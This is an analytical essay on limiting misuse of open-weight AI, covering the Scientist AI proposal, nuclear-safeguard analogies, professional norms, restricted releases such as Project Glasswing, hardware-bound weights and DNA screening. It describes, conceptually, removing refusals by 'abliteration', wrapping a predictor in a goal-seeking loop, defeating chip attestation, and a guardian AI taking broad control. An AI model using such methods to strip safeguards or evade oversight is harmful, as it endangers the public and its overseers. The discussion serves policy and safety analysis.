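A verified program gives its honest users fewer reasons to change it. Klein and colleagues point out that one of the most common kinds of change, fixing programming errors, no longer happens. Other changes take a lot of work if the developers want to keep the proof valid. One new feature affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify. But someone who doesn't care about the proof could delete a security check and compile the rest, and the altered program would probably still run. Users leave such checks in place because the checks protect them.

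Modern AI models are at the other extreme. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has nearly 120 billion weights. Reading them all at one per second would take about 3,700 years and reveal almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning of its own. The program that runs the model is fairly short, but it mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so we could prove that it does this correctly and still know little about what the model will output for a bad actor.

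Researchers understand some of what happens inside models, and this has made safeguards easier to remove. In 2024 researchers found that refusals in a range of open models depended largely on one pattern in their internal signals. Erasing the pattern removes most refusals without retraining, and this is how people make "abliterated" models. A design in which one small component provided all the safety would have the same weakness, since anyone who could find the component to check it could also delete it. Making the safety component simple therefore makes it easier to separate from the rest of the model, unless it also does something the user needs.

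Saltzer and Schroeder thought a protection should work even if attackers know its design, as long as they lack a key or password. They considered it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has no key left to withhold.

### A predictor without goals

In at least one proposed design, a kind of safety would be inseparable from usefulness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing any goals. Yoshua Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

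Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could only answer questions, and it would not prefer one outcome to another. One part, the world model, would produce theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, would use those theories to calculate how likely an answer Y is, given a question X:

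P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data)

The sum covers every theory T and weights each one by its probability given the data. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help a patient. A theory with a probability of 70 percent gives the drug a 90 percent chance of working, and a rival theory with a probability of 30 percent gives it a 20 percent chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 percent. For given data and starting assumptions, only one answer is correct, so a perfect Scientist AI could not choose an answer for its effect on the doctor. A real one would only approximate the correct answer, though Bengio and colleagues expect it to come closer with more computing power.

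In this design, the system's usefulness depends on its honesty, because retraining it to steer people with its answers would make its probabilities wrong and leave the owner with a worse predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026 by a team led by Bengio, gives a formal version of the argument. Developers would train the predictor without any signal about the consequences of its answers, so training could not reward it for making something happen. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to emerge by accident.

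The danger that the design addresses is indeed accidental. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as AI systems quietly becoming goal-directed in ways their designers never intended. A bad actor, though, can supply a goal on purpose, with a short program that does the following:

1. List the actions that are possible in the present situation.
2. Ask the Scientist AI how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
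3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the description of the situation and start again.

In symbols, the program chooses the action a that maximises P(G | a, s), where G is the goal and s is the situation. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar conversion, in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and has other software carry out the answer. They add that someone could do this by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor as part of an agent. Some bad actors would not need an agent, because they could use the predictor's answers directly to design a biological weapon or tailor propaganda.

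The conversion leaves the predictor intact, and it works better when the predictor is more accurate. A bad actor would therefore want to keep the kind of safety that nobody can remove without breaking the Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail against misuse. Another copy of the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if the estimate was above a set limit. Someone with their own copy could leave out the guardrail or use its estimates to search for the actions most likely to cause harm.

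The version of the design in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explicitly separates the Predictor from a Scaffold, which decides which outputs the system uses. The Scaffold must select them by criteria that people have written down in advance and that others can audit. This should make a developer more accountable, but it puts the protection against misuse in a component that the owner of a downloaded copy could replace.

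Bengio and colleagues stress that technical solutions alone cannot deal with the risks of misuse, and they call for laws, regulation and treaties as well. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a safe method could still be a danger "in the wrong hands", which is one reason LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

### Denatured fuel and locked warheads

People have hoped to make dangerous technology safe to share since the early days of nuclear policy. In 1946, advisers to the US government, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed an international authority to control uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Individual countries could still run reactors on "denatured" fuel. Engineers denature uranium by diluting uranium-235, the form used in bombs, with uranium-238. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two because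 they are forms of the same element. The advisers thought a similar method would work for plutonium. They knew a country could reverse the process, but expected this to require complex plants and a lot of skill.

The hope for a design that cannot be repurposed failed with plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the isotopes that weapon designers try to avoid.

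Denaturing worked much better for uranium. Fuel counts as low-enriched if less than 20 percent of its uranium is uranium-235, and nobody can make a practical bomb from it without enriching it further. The United States and the Soviet Union had supplied many countries with research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. In 1978 the US government started a programme to convert such reactors to low-enriched fuel. Engineers had to develop denser fuels so that the reactors would still perform well. Since then, more than a hundred reactors and medical-isotope plants have converted or closed, leaving fewer places where a thief could find bomb material. Dozens of other reactors, including some of the most powerful, still use highly enriched fuel.

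The programme also helped make low-enriched fuel the usual choice for new research reactors, though Germany opened one near Munich in 2004 that used highly enriched uranium, despite American objections.

Low-enriched fuel is a strong barrier to building a bomb, even though enriching uranium to just under 20 percent takes roughly nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. The last tenth still requires specialised equipment that few states have. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that has never learned the dangerous material. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, restoring the missing ability also took a small share of the original effort, but it required only computers and suitable text.

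Coded locks on warheads address a different danger, that someone will get hold of a finished weapon. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some of them lightly guarded, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for them. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Designers put later versions deep inside the weapon to make them hard to reach, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. There is no public record of anyone detonating a stolen nuclear weapon, though this is partly because the weapons were guarded.

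Ukraine also once held locked weapons, and it had far more resources than a thief. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the codes, so Ukraine could not simply take over the weapons. It sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have got past the locks, so the locks probably could only have delayed the weapons' use, not prevented it.

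Even the owners of a weapon may weaken a lock that gets in their way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that the US Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until the 1970s, because commanders worried more about delays in wartime than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force has denied this.

A code restrains the person holding a weapon because someone else keeps part of what is needed to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the same principle for computers, and give the example of a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people each enter the correct command. But the publisher of an open-weight model releases everything needed to use it. The designers of all the nuclear measures assumed that somebody would try to alter the technology and made success slow or difficult, while governments continued to guard the material.

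### What could a norm do to the odds?

A professional norm does not bind people who intend harm. Someone willing to kill thousands of people will not give up on a system because engineers think it is absurd. But a norm can affect which systems such people can get and who will help them.

The potential gain is large. With ten million holders who each have a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe was about 63 percent. If a norm reduced each holder's chance, p, to one in a billion, the yearly risk would be:

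1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1%

If the number of holders then grew to a billion, the yearly risk would return to 63 percent. But a hundredfold fall in p would still be a large improvement, and nobody would have to lose access. Howard also feared that large companies could capture a licensing agency, and a norm doesn't need one. People who favour wide access therefore have good reason to want such a norm.

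To see how strong the norm would have to be, we can split p into three factors:

p = b × a × s

Here b is the share of holders who would attempt an attack in a given year if they could get a model to help them, a is the share of those who do get one, and s is the share of the resulting attacks that succeed. Suppose, again using invented values, that b is one in a million and s is one in ten. If every would-be attacker can get an altered model, a is 100 percent and p is one in ten million. A norm among engineers would mostly reduce a.

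| Would-be attackers who get an altered model | p | Yearly risk with ten million holders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 50% | 1 in 20 million | 39% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1.0% |

If a norm kept altered models from half of all would-be attackers, the yearly risk would be 39 percent. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, the norm would have to stop 99 out of 100 would-be attackers.

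A norm against altering safe designs would be difficult to make strong enough, because one published copy of an altered model can supply everyone. Suppose that 1,000 people can remove the safeguards from a leading open model, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of publishing the result within a year. At least one of them is almost certain to publish. If a stronger norm cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the probability that somebody published a copy would still be 63 percent. With only ten capable people and a 1 percent chance each, it would be about 10 percent. A norm would therefore achieve much more if removing safeguards also took rare skills, which it does not at present.

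If a norm against altering public models eliminated 99 percent of the thousands of altered models that people now share openly, dozens would remain, and a bad actor would need only one good copy. Such a norm therefore seems very unlikely to reduce risk a hundredfold. A norm among the few companies that release leading models could do more, because they decide whether to release models that others can alter, but one company that ignored it could undo much of the benefit.

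Norms may do more to deprive bad actors of human help. Suppose an attack needs four specialists, and each one approached has a 10 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all four agree is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If a stronger norm halves each specialist's chance of agreeing, the combined chance falls sixteenfold, to one in 160,000. In reality, an organiser can approach more people or recruit within a group that has its own norms. The cult Aum Shinrikyo attracted trained scientists, who made the nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

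But capable AI can replace some of these people. If a model does the work of three of the four specialists, the organiser has to persuade only one person. The same norm then only halves the chance of success, from 10 percent to 5 percent. AI also removes three people who might have gone to the police.

### Could such a norm take hold?

Norms spread easily when they make work easier or products better. Memory-safe languages became popular at Google partly because they saved programmers time. Many people alter AI models because they find the safe version worse. A novelist may want a violent scene, and a security engineer may want to test an exploit. Developers could weaken these motives by reducing mistaken refusals and by giving vetted researchers models with fewer restrictions.

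This could make downloading an altered model stronger evidence of bad intent, though it would not remove every such model. Suppose that 100,000 people download an altered model and ten of them are bad actors. Knowing that someone downloaded it then tells a hosting site almost nothing about that person's intent. If all but 990 of the honest users lost interest, one downloader in a hundred would be a bad actor, and the site would have more reason to ask why anybody wanted the model.

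Taken literally, a norm against altering AI would also stop hospitals from adapting models and researchers from testing how well safeguards work. Under a better norm, people could change a model but would test its safeguards afterwards, and would not publish a version that would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Engineers might well accept this norm, especially since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards without anyone noticing.

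A profession also needs a workable safe design before it can find the alternatives absurd. Russell thinks that researchers must first agree on basic ideas and design templates, so that policymakers know what to require. His own textbook, which more than 1,300 universities use, shows how much of that work remained. He rewrote the opening chapters around 2020 to reject fixed objectives, but acknowledged that the technical chapters still assumed them because the field had not yet developed the replacements. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues still described the leading companies as focused on building agents that pursue goals. The Scientist AI will have to compete with those agents, and critics doubt that it can catch up in time.

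Bridges, too, needed more than custom to become safe. Russell has pointed out that designers need professional qualifications, inspectors check the work, and some bridges still fall down. He hopes for a far milder norm than the fictional one he mentions in *If We Succeed*. The societies in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* ban all intelligent machines, both by law and as a cultural imperative.

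By 2018 scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to create babies with edited genes. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway, and several colleagues who had known of his plans failed to stop him. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. A norm this strong may keep violations rare, which is valuable when each one does limited harm but much less reassuring if a single violation could start a pandemic.

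A norm is more likely to influence the careless builder in the second system problem, who copies a safe AI but does the safety work badly. That builder does not want a catastrophe and would probably use a safe design if it were standard, well tested and no harder to build than the alternative.

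## What can limit misuse if the design cannot?

Bad actors will ignore norms and remove safeguards. Governments and developers can still limit who gets a dangerous capability, tie models to hardware that their holders cannot alter, or prepare society for attackers who have the capability anyway.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Developers can tell defenders from attackers, and nobody else offers a comparable model freely | Many honest users wait or go without | A jailbreak, a theft, a false identity or a rival's open release |
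| Binding to hardware | A chip can keep a secret from its owner | Users cannot freely study or adapt the model | Someone extracts one copy, or trains a similar model elsewhere |
| Resilience | Defences can spread before the ability does | Everyone with something to protect has to spend money and effort | Repairs come too slowly, or the first attack does irreparable damage |

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

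Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and offered it first to organisations with important software to defend. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through hosted services and never received the weights. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use and promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

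By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, if they met its security requirements. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

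Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Some took less time.

| Restricted model | Comparable model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, a hosted model from OpenAI, April 2026 | Less than a month |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, open weights, August 2026 | About 4 months, for browser exploits |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published in November 2026 | About 5 months, for attacks on simulated networks |

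The last comparison comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute used three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then.

Some observers doubted that the restriction had kept much from attackers. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses of software flaws that Anthropic had presented. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models had become so useful for attacks that nobody could reserve the ability for well-meaning users. But Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to write an exploit for a flaw as well as find it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and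 found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The restriction therefore probably delayed attackers' access to exploit writing, the scarcer skill, by a few months.

### Restricting behaviour instead of the model

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but restricted what most people could do with it. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the model was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked get fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least, under closer monitoring. Members with the most permissive access must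 also protect their accounts against phishing, because a criminal who stole a defender's login would gain the same access.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for code to attack a published flaw in a web framework. The standard version refuses and offers to help detect the flaw instead. The version for vetted defenders writes the code and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks to try the attack on a live website, that version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to do it. Whether this is a crime depends on whether the website's owner agreed, which is not clear from the request. OpenAI says that wider access will require better ways to establish who is asking, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

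GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly more permissive than the standard model, not more capable, so someone who gets past the standard model's safeguards gains roughly what vetted users have. Members of the public could not jailbreak Mythos Preview because they had no access to any version of it. In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It has since adopted an arrangement similar to OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that limit it in risky areas. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos.

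OpenAI went further in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company strengthened its protections and still released the model broadly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers received its full hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI would not name. Fortune added that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue,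 so the company has a financial interest in deciding who can use its best tools for defence.

### What restricted access costs

Restricted access first protects those who are admitted. By June, Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Many of the others benefit indirectly, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, all their users get the fix. A hospital that runs its own unusual software does not benefit in this way.

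Users also give up some privacy and independence. By default, Anthropic keeps what people send to Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, although it is developing a way to monitor use on the customer's own systems. A government can also cut off access to a hosted model, as the US government did in 2026 when it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A defender who depended on the model would have lost it suddenly, which could not happen with a downloaded copy.

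Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that safety work can create a false sense of security. Restricted release can do the same if people assume that attackers can't get a model that is withheld from the public. The value of restricted release depends on what defenders do before a comparable open model is released.

### Keeping a discovery secret

A dangerous discovery can be harder to contain than a model, because someone else can make it independently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two new attacks that Mythos Preview had helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and the other applied to a simplified version of the most widely used cipher, but neither affected any system in use.

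Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

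Press reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, had asked the companies to pause such research. The agency disputed this, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' own account supports her on this point, since two of them found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted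 in July, Matthew Green, another cryptographer, saw it as fortunate that AI was becoming good at breaking codes just as the world was choosing new ones.

Secrecy is most useful when a repair already exists and people need time to install it, as they do here. But it cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and will be able to read after learning of the weakness. The new safeguards on the models can also limit independent testing, because a cryptographer who wants to test a cipher makes the same request as an attacker. A model that refuses both will leave more of the testing to the companies.

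### Releasing weights in tiers

Hosted access gives up many of the benefits of open weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes to keep some of them by making openness depend on how safe a developer can show a particular model to be. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would set thresholds for danger and work with specialists in fields such as biology to test models against specific threats. The developer would then choose how to release the model:

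- Anyone could download a model that stayed below the thresholds, as most would at present.
- Researchers with checked credentials could download a more dangerous model if it had clear scientific value. UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million people, already screens researchers in this way.
- Others could experiment with a model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.
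- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

The proposal would preserve open access to most models and could loosen the rules as safeguards improved. But giving weights to trusted researchers relies on every one of them to keep the weights secure. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Sandboxes avoid that problem, though someone must fund and supervise them.

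The thresholds also have to bind every leading developer. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. *Beyond the Binary* notes that DeepSeek updated its open R1 model the same month, and that R1 outscored Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. That measure did not test whether a model could help make weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But no common standard required anyone to check before the updated R1 was released.

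### Weights that run only on approved chips

Encrypted weights that work only inside approved chips would let people run a model on their own premises but not read or alter it. Each approved chip would contain a secret key that its maker put there and that never leaves the chip. Running the model would then work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the encrypted file to the user.
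2. The user's chip produces a signed report that identifies the chip and the software running on it. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version with its safeguards in place.
4. The server sends the key to the weights, locked so that only that chip can open it.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory and returns only the model's answers.

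Encryption alone would not stop an authorised user from altering the model. *Beyond the Binary* mentions Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's weights individually so that only someone with the key can use them properly. On an ordinary computer, though, a user with the key can also recover the weights and pass them on.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious use of such hardware. Their chips would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met safety requirements, and would erase their keys if they detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system could not get around a correct proof, because it cannot do what is mathematically impossible. But a proof about hardware applies only to an idealised device, and someone with a laboratory can attack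 the real one. Writing the requirements also means defining what counts as harm, which nobody knows how to do for misuse in general.

Parts of the simpler scheme exist. Nvidia's data-centre chips now regularly include protected processing with attestation, mainly so that customers can use a cloud service without letting its operator read their data. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that a hostile owner can defeat this kind of protection. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record signals between a server's processor and its memory and extract the keys that sign attestation reports. The researchers could also make an Nvidia chip appear to be running under protection when it was not. Intel and AMD, which made the processors, do not claim to protect against an attacker with physical access, but a person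 who wants to misuse a model on their own machine has that access. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, which would require a proof before running a program, remain a proposal.

Even very good locks would protect only the weights inside them. A single leaked copy would run on ordinary chips, and a model that another company trained independently would not be locked. To stop people from using either, nearly every powerful chip in the world, including the millions already sold, would have to block unapproved models. Whoever issued the approvals would then control much of the world's computing, an extreme form of the concentrated power that critics of restriction fear.

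### Using the time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that restrictions on an AI ability will become less effective over time. The first company to develop the ability may need enormous computing power, but better methods and cheaper chips then bring it within reach of more and more people. Governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep it from them. Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants societies to use it to prepare. Restricting access can protect this time, but achieves little if nobody prepares.

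Patching software can be difficult even with AI's help. Anthropic says defenders are no longer limited by finding flaws, but by the work of confirming each one, reporting it to the software's maintainers, writing a repair and getting users to install it. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs and check new programs before release. But a hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an examination to install a repair, and a volunteer who maintains a small software library may suddenly receive hundreds of reports.

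Suppose that defenders find a flaw on the day that a restricted model appears. The repair is ready after f months, and from then on half of the remaining users install it every h months. If a comparable open model arrives after L months, the share of users still exposed is:

2^(−(L − f)/h)

With a lag of four to seven months, the range that UK AISI measured in July, invented values for the other two numbers give these results:

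| Repair and installation | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in 1 month, half install every month | 13% | 2% |
| Ready in 3 months, half install every month | 50% | 6% |
| Ready in 1 month, half install every 6 months | 71% | 50% |

Three extra months help fairly little where people are slow to install repairs. Publishing a repair can even harm those who do not install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. In an August 2026 letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that defenders had only a "limited window", and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put that window at months. Automatic updates and help for organisations without security staff may therefore be worth more than another list of flaws.

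### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, the time could go into guarding the step between a design on a computer and a physical virus. Researchers usually order long pieces of DNA from companies rather than making them themselves. Many of these companies compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer learned what to order from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, and honest customers usually don't notice it.

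Screening of DNA orders has large gaps. In a 2023 test that the FBI knew about, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT tried to order disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. The group had set out to deceive the companies' screening software, so not all of the companies were careless, but a terrorist would try to deceive it too. Some companies do not screen at all, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines to make DNA themselves. Laws requiring screening by every company and in every machine would close some of these gaps at a modest cost.

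AI can also help people get around screening. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but might still work, and screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing the results in *Science* in October 2025, the team privately told the software's makers about the problem and helped them improve it. The improved software caught about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers and did not make the toxins, so they could not be sure which ones were dangerous.

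Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. That gives societies time, although criminal gangs may change faster than hospitals. Project Glasswing seems to be an example of this neglect. Anthropic set aside 25 times as much for credits to use its model as for donations to open-source security groups, some of whose members have to repair the software.

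### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In software, the answer may change as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argue that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. A simple version of their reasoning starts with a program that has N flaws. If attackers and defenders each find a share p of them independently, and defenders repair what they find, the attackers are left with an average of:

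N × p × (1 − p)

The table shows what happens with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number left to attackers | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When attackers and defenders both find few flaws, better tools for finding them help attackers, because most of the flaws they find are new to the defenders. Once both sides can find nearly all the flaws, few are left for attackers to exploit. But an attacker may need only one, so defenders have to be extremely thorough before they are safe.

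Defenders have some advantages that the formula omits. They can search first, use stronger models and read source code that attackers may not have. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so each repair is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used. But new code brings new flaws, and repairs protect only people who install them. AI probably favours attackers in the next few years wherever updates are slow, as they may be at a small water company. In the long run, it probably favours defenders whose software is well maintained, which may include banks and phone makers.

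Attacks are harder in biology than in software, but the balance still looks worse for defenders because a vaccine reaches people much more slowly than a software repair. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and production took until December, when American regulators authorised it. AI could shorten the design by only those few days. It might speed up trials and manufacturing more, but people's bodies would still need time to respond to the vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but a highly contagious virus could spread around the world in less time.

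Unlike vaccines, better ventilation, protective masks and monitoring of sewage for unusual genetic material work without anyone knowing in advance which pathogen an attacker will choose. But they take years to deploy and cost money even if no attack comes. Until they are in place, keeping an attacker from getting the ability or the materials matters much more in biology than in software, where recovery is usually possible.

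### An AI that polices the others

A more drastic defence would be to build a safe AI first and have it protect everyone from later, dangerous ones. dynomight calls this a guardian and points out that many ways of making an AI safe would also make it a poor guardian. An AI with deliberately limited abilities would lose to an attacker without those limits. One that only answers questions could not act, and one shut off from the outside world could not stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes.

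The guardian would therefore need broad powers. dynomight imagines it controlling every weapons system and monitoring the world's living things for new plagues, with permission to release its own virus as an antidote. Even that might not be enough if its safety measures also made it slower or less intelligent than its rivals. Unless safety happened not to reduce its ability, it would have to prevent anyone from building another AI or rely on its head start forever. A commenter on the essay suspected that every major AI laboratory had an unspoken plan to prevent all rivals.

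A hidden fault in such a guardian could do as much damage as the attacks it was meant to prevent, and whoever controlled its instructions would have a means of ruling everyone else. Even a very accurate guardian would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose it watched a billion users, 1,000 of whom were planning an attack, and it caught 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly accused 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would catch 990 attackers and accuse about a million innocent people.

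dynomight assumes an enemy much more intelligent than its human defenders. Against a terrorist with a downloaded model, the defenders can usually have a better one. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that closed models, if they are aligned, could use their lead to warn people and help them prepare. Protective AI can then take the form of many systems with narrow jobs, such as checking DNA orders or watching a hospital's network, under different owners. One of them could fail or fall into the wrong hands without giving anyone control over the rest. This would not be enough if an attacker's system became far more capable than all of them, which is the case that dynomight has in mind.

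### Acting before or after a first disaster

Alexander is willing to wait for a limited disaster before restricting open weights because he thinks people resent even the smallest burden of preparing for a disaster, then demand drastic action after the first sign of one. He cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. He concludes that campaigners should press for early action only when the first sign would come too late. He thinks this is true of an AI takeover, but that hacking and bioterrorism will start small. He admits that accepting the losses from a limited disaster sounds callous, but believes the benefits of open weights justify giving defenders a chance to prove him wrong.

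Waiting for evidence of harm before acting is much riskier with open weights than with hosted models, because a government that bans open weights after an attack can stop only future releases. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. Guest and colleagues recommended that developers keep the ability to correct a bad release decision, which they lose when they publish the weights.

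Alexander's plan can survive this objection if the small disaster comes before anyone releases a model that makes a very large one possible. Suppose that small attacks occur at random, r times a year on average, and that t years pass between the release of a model that enables small attacks and one that enables a catastrophe. The chance of at least one warning is:

1 − e^(−rt)

If t is six months, four attacks a year would give an 86 percent chance of a warning, while one attack every two years would give 22 percent. If governments needed four months to identify the cause and pass a law, only attacks in the first two months would help, and the chances would fall to 49 and 8 percent. These attack rates are invented, but hacking is clearly closer to the frequent case and bioterrorism to the rare one. For biology, Alexander's plan therefore depends heavily on his expectation that hacking will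 alarm governments first.

Governments could also decide in advance which restrictions a dangerous capability would trigger. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will not release it without certain protections. Because the trigger is a test result, the protections can apply before anyone dies, and models below the threshold can stay open. For biology, the test could be a trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work with help from an unrestricted copy of the model. Developers would have to run the trial before publishing the weights, and a law would have to compel those who preferred not to know the result.
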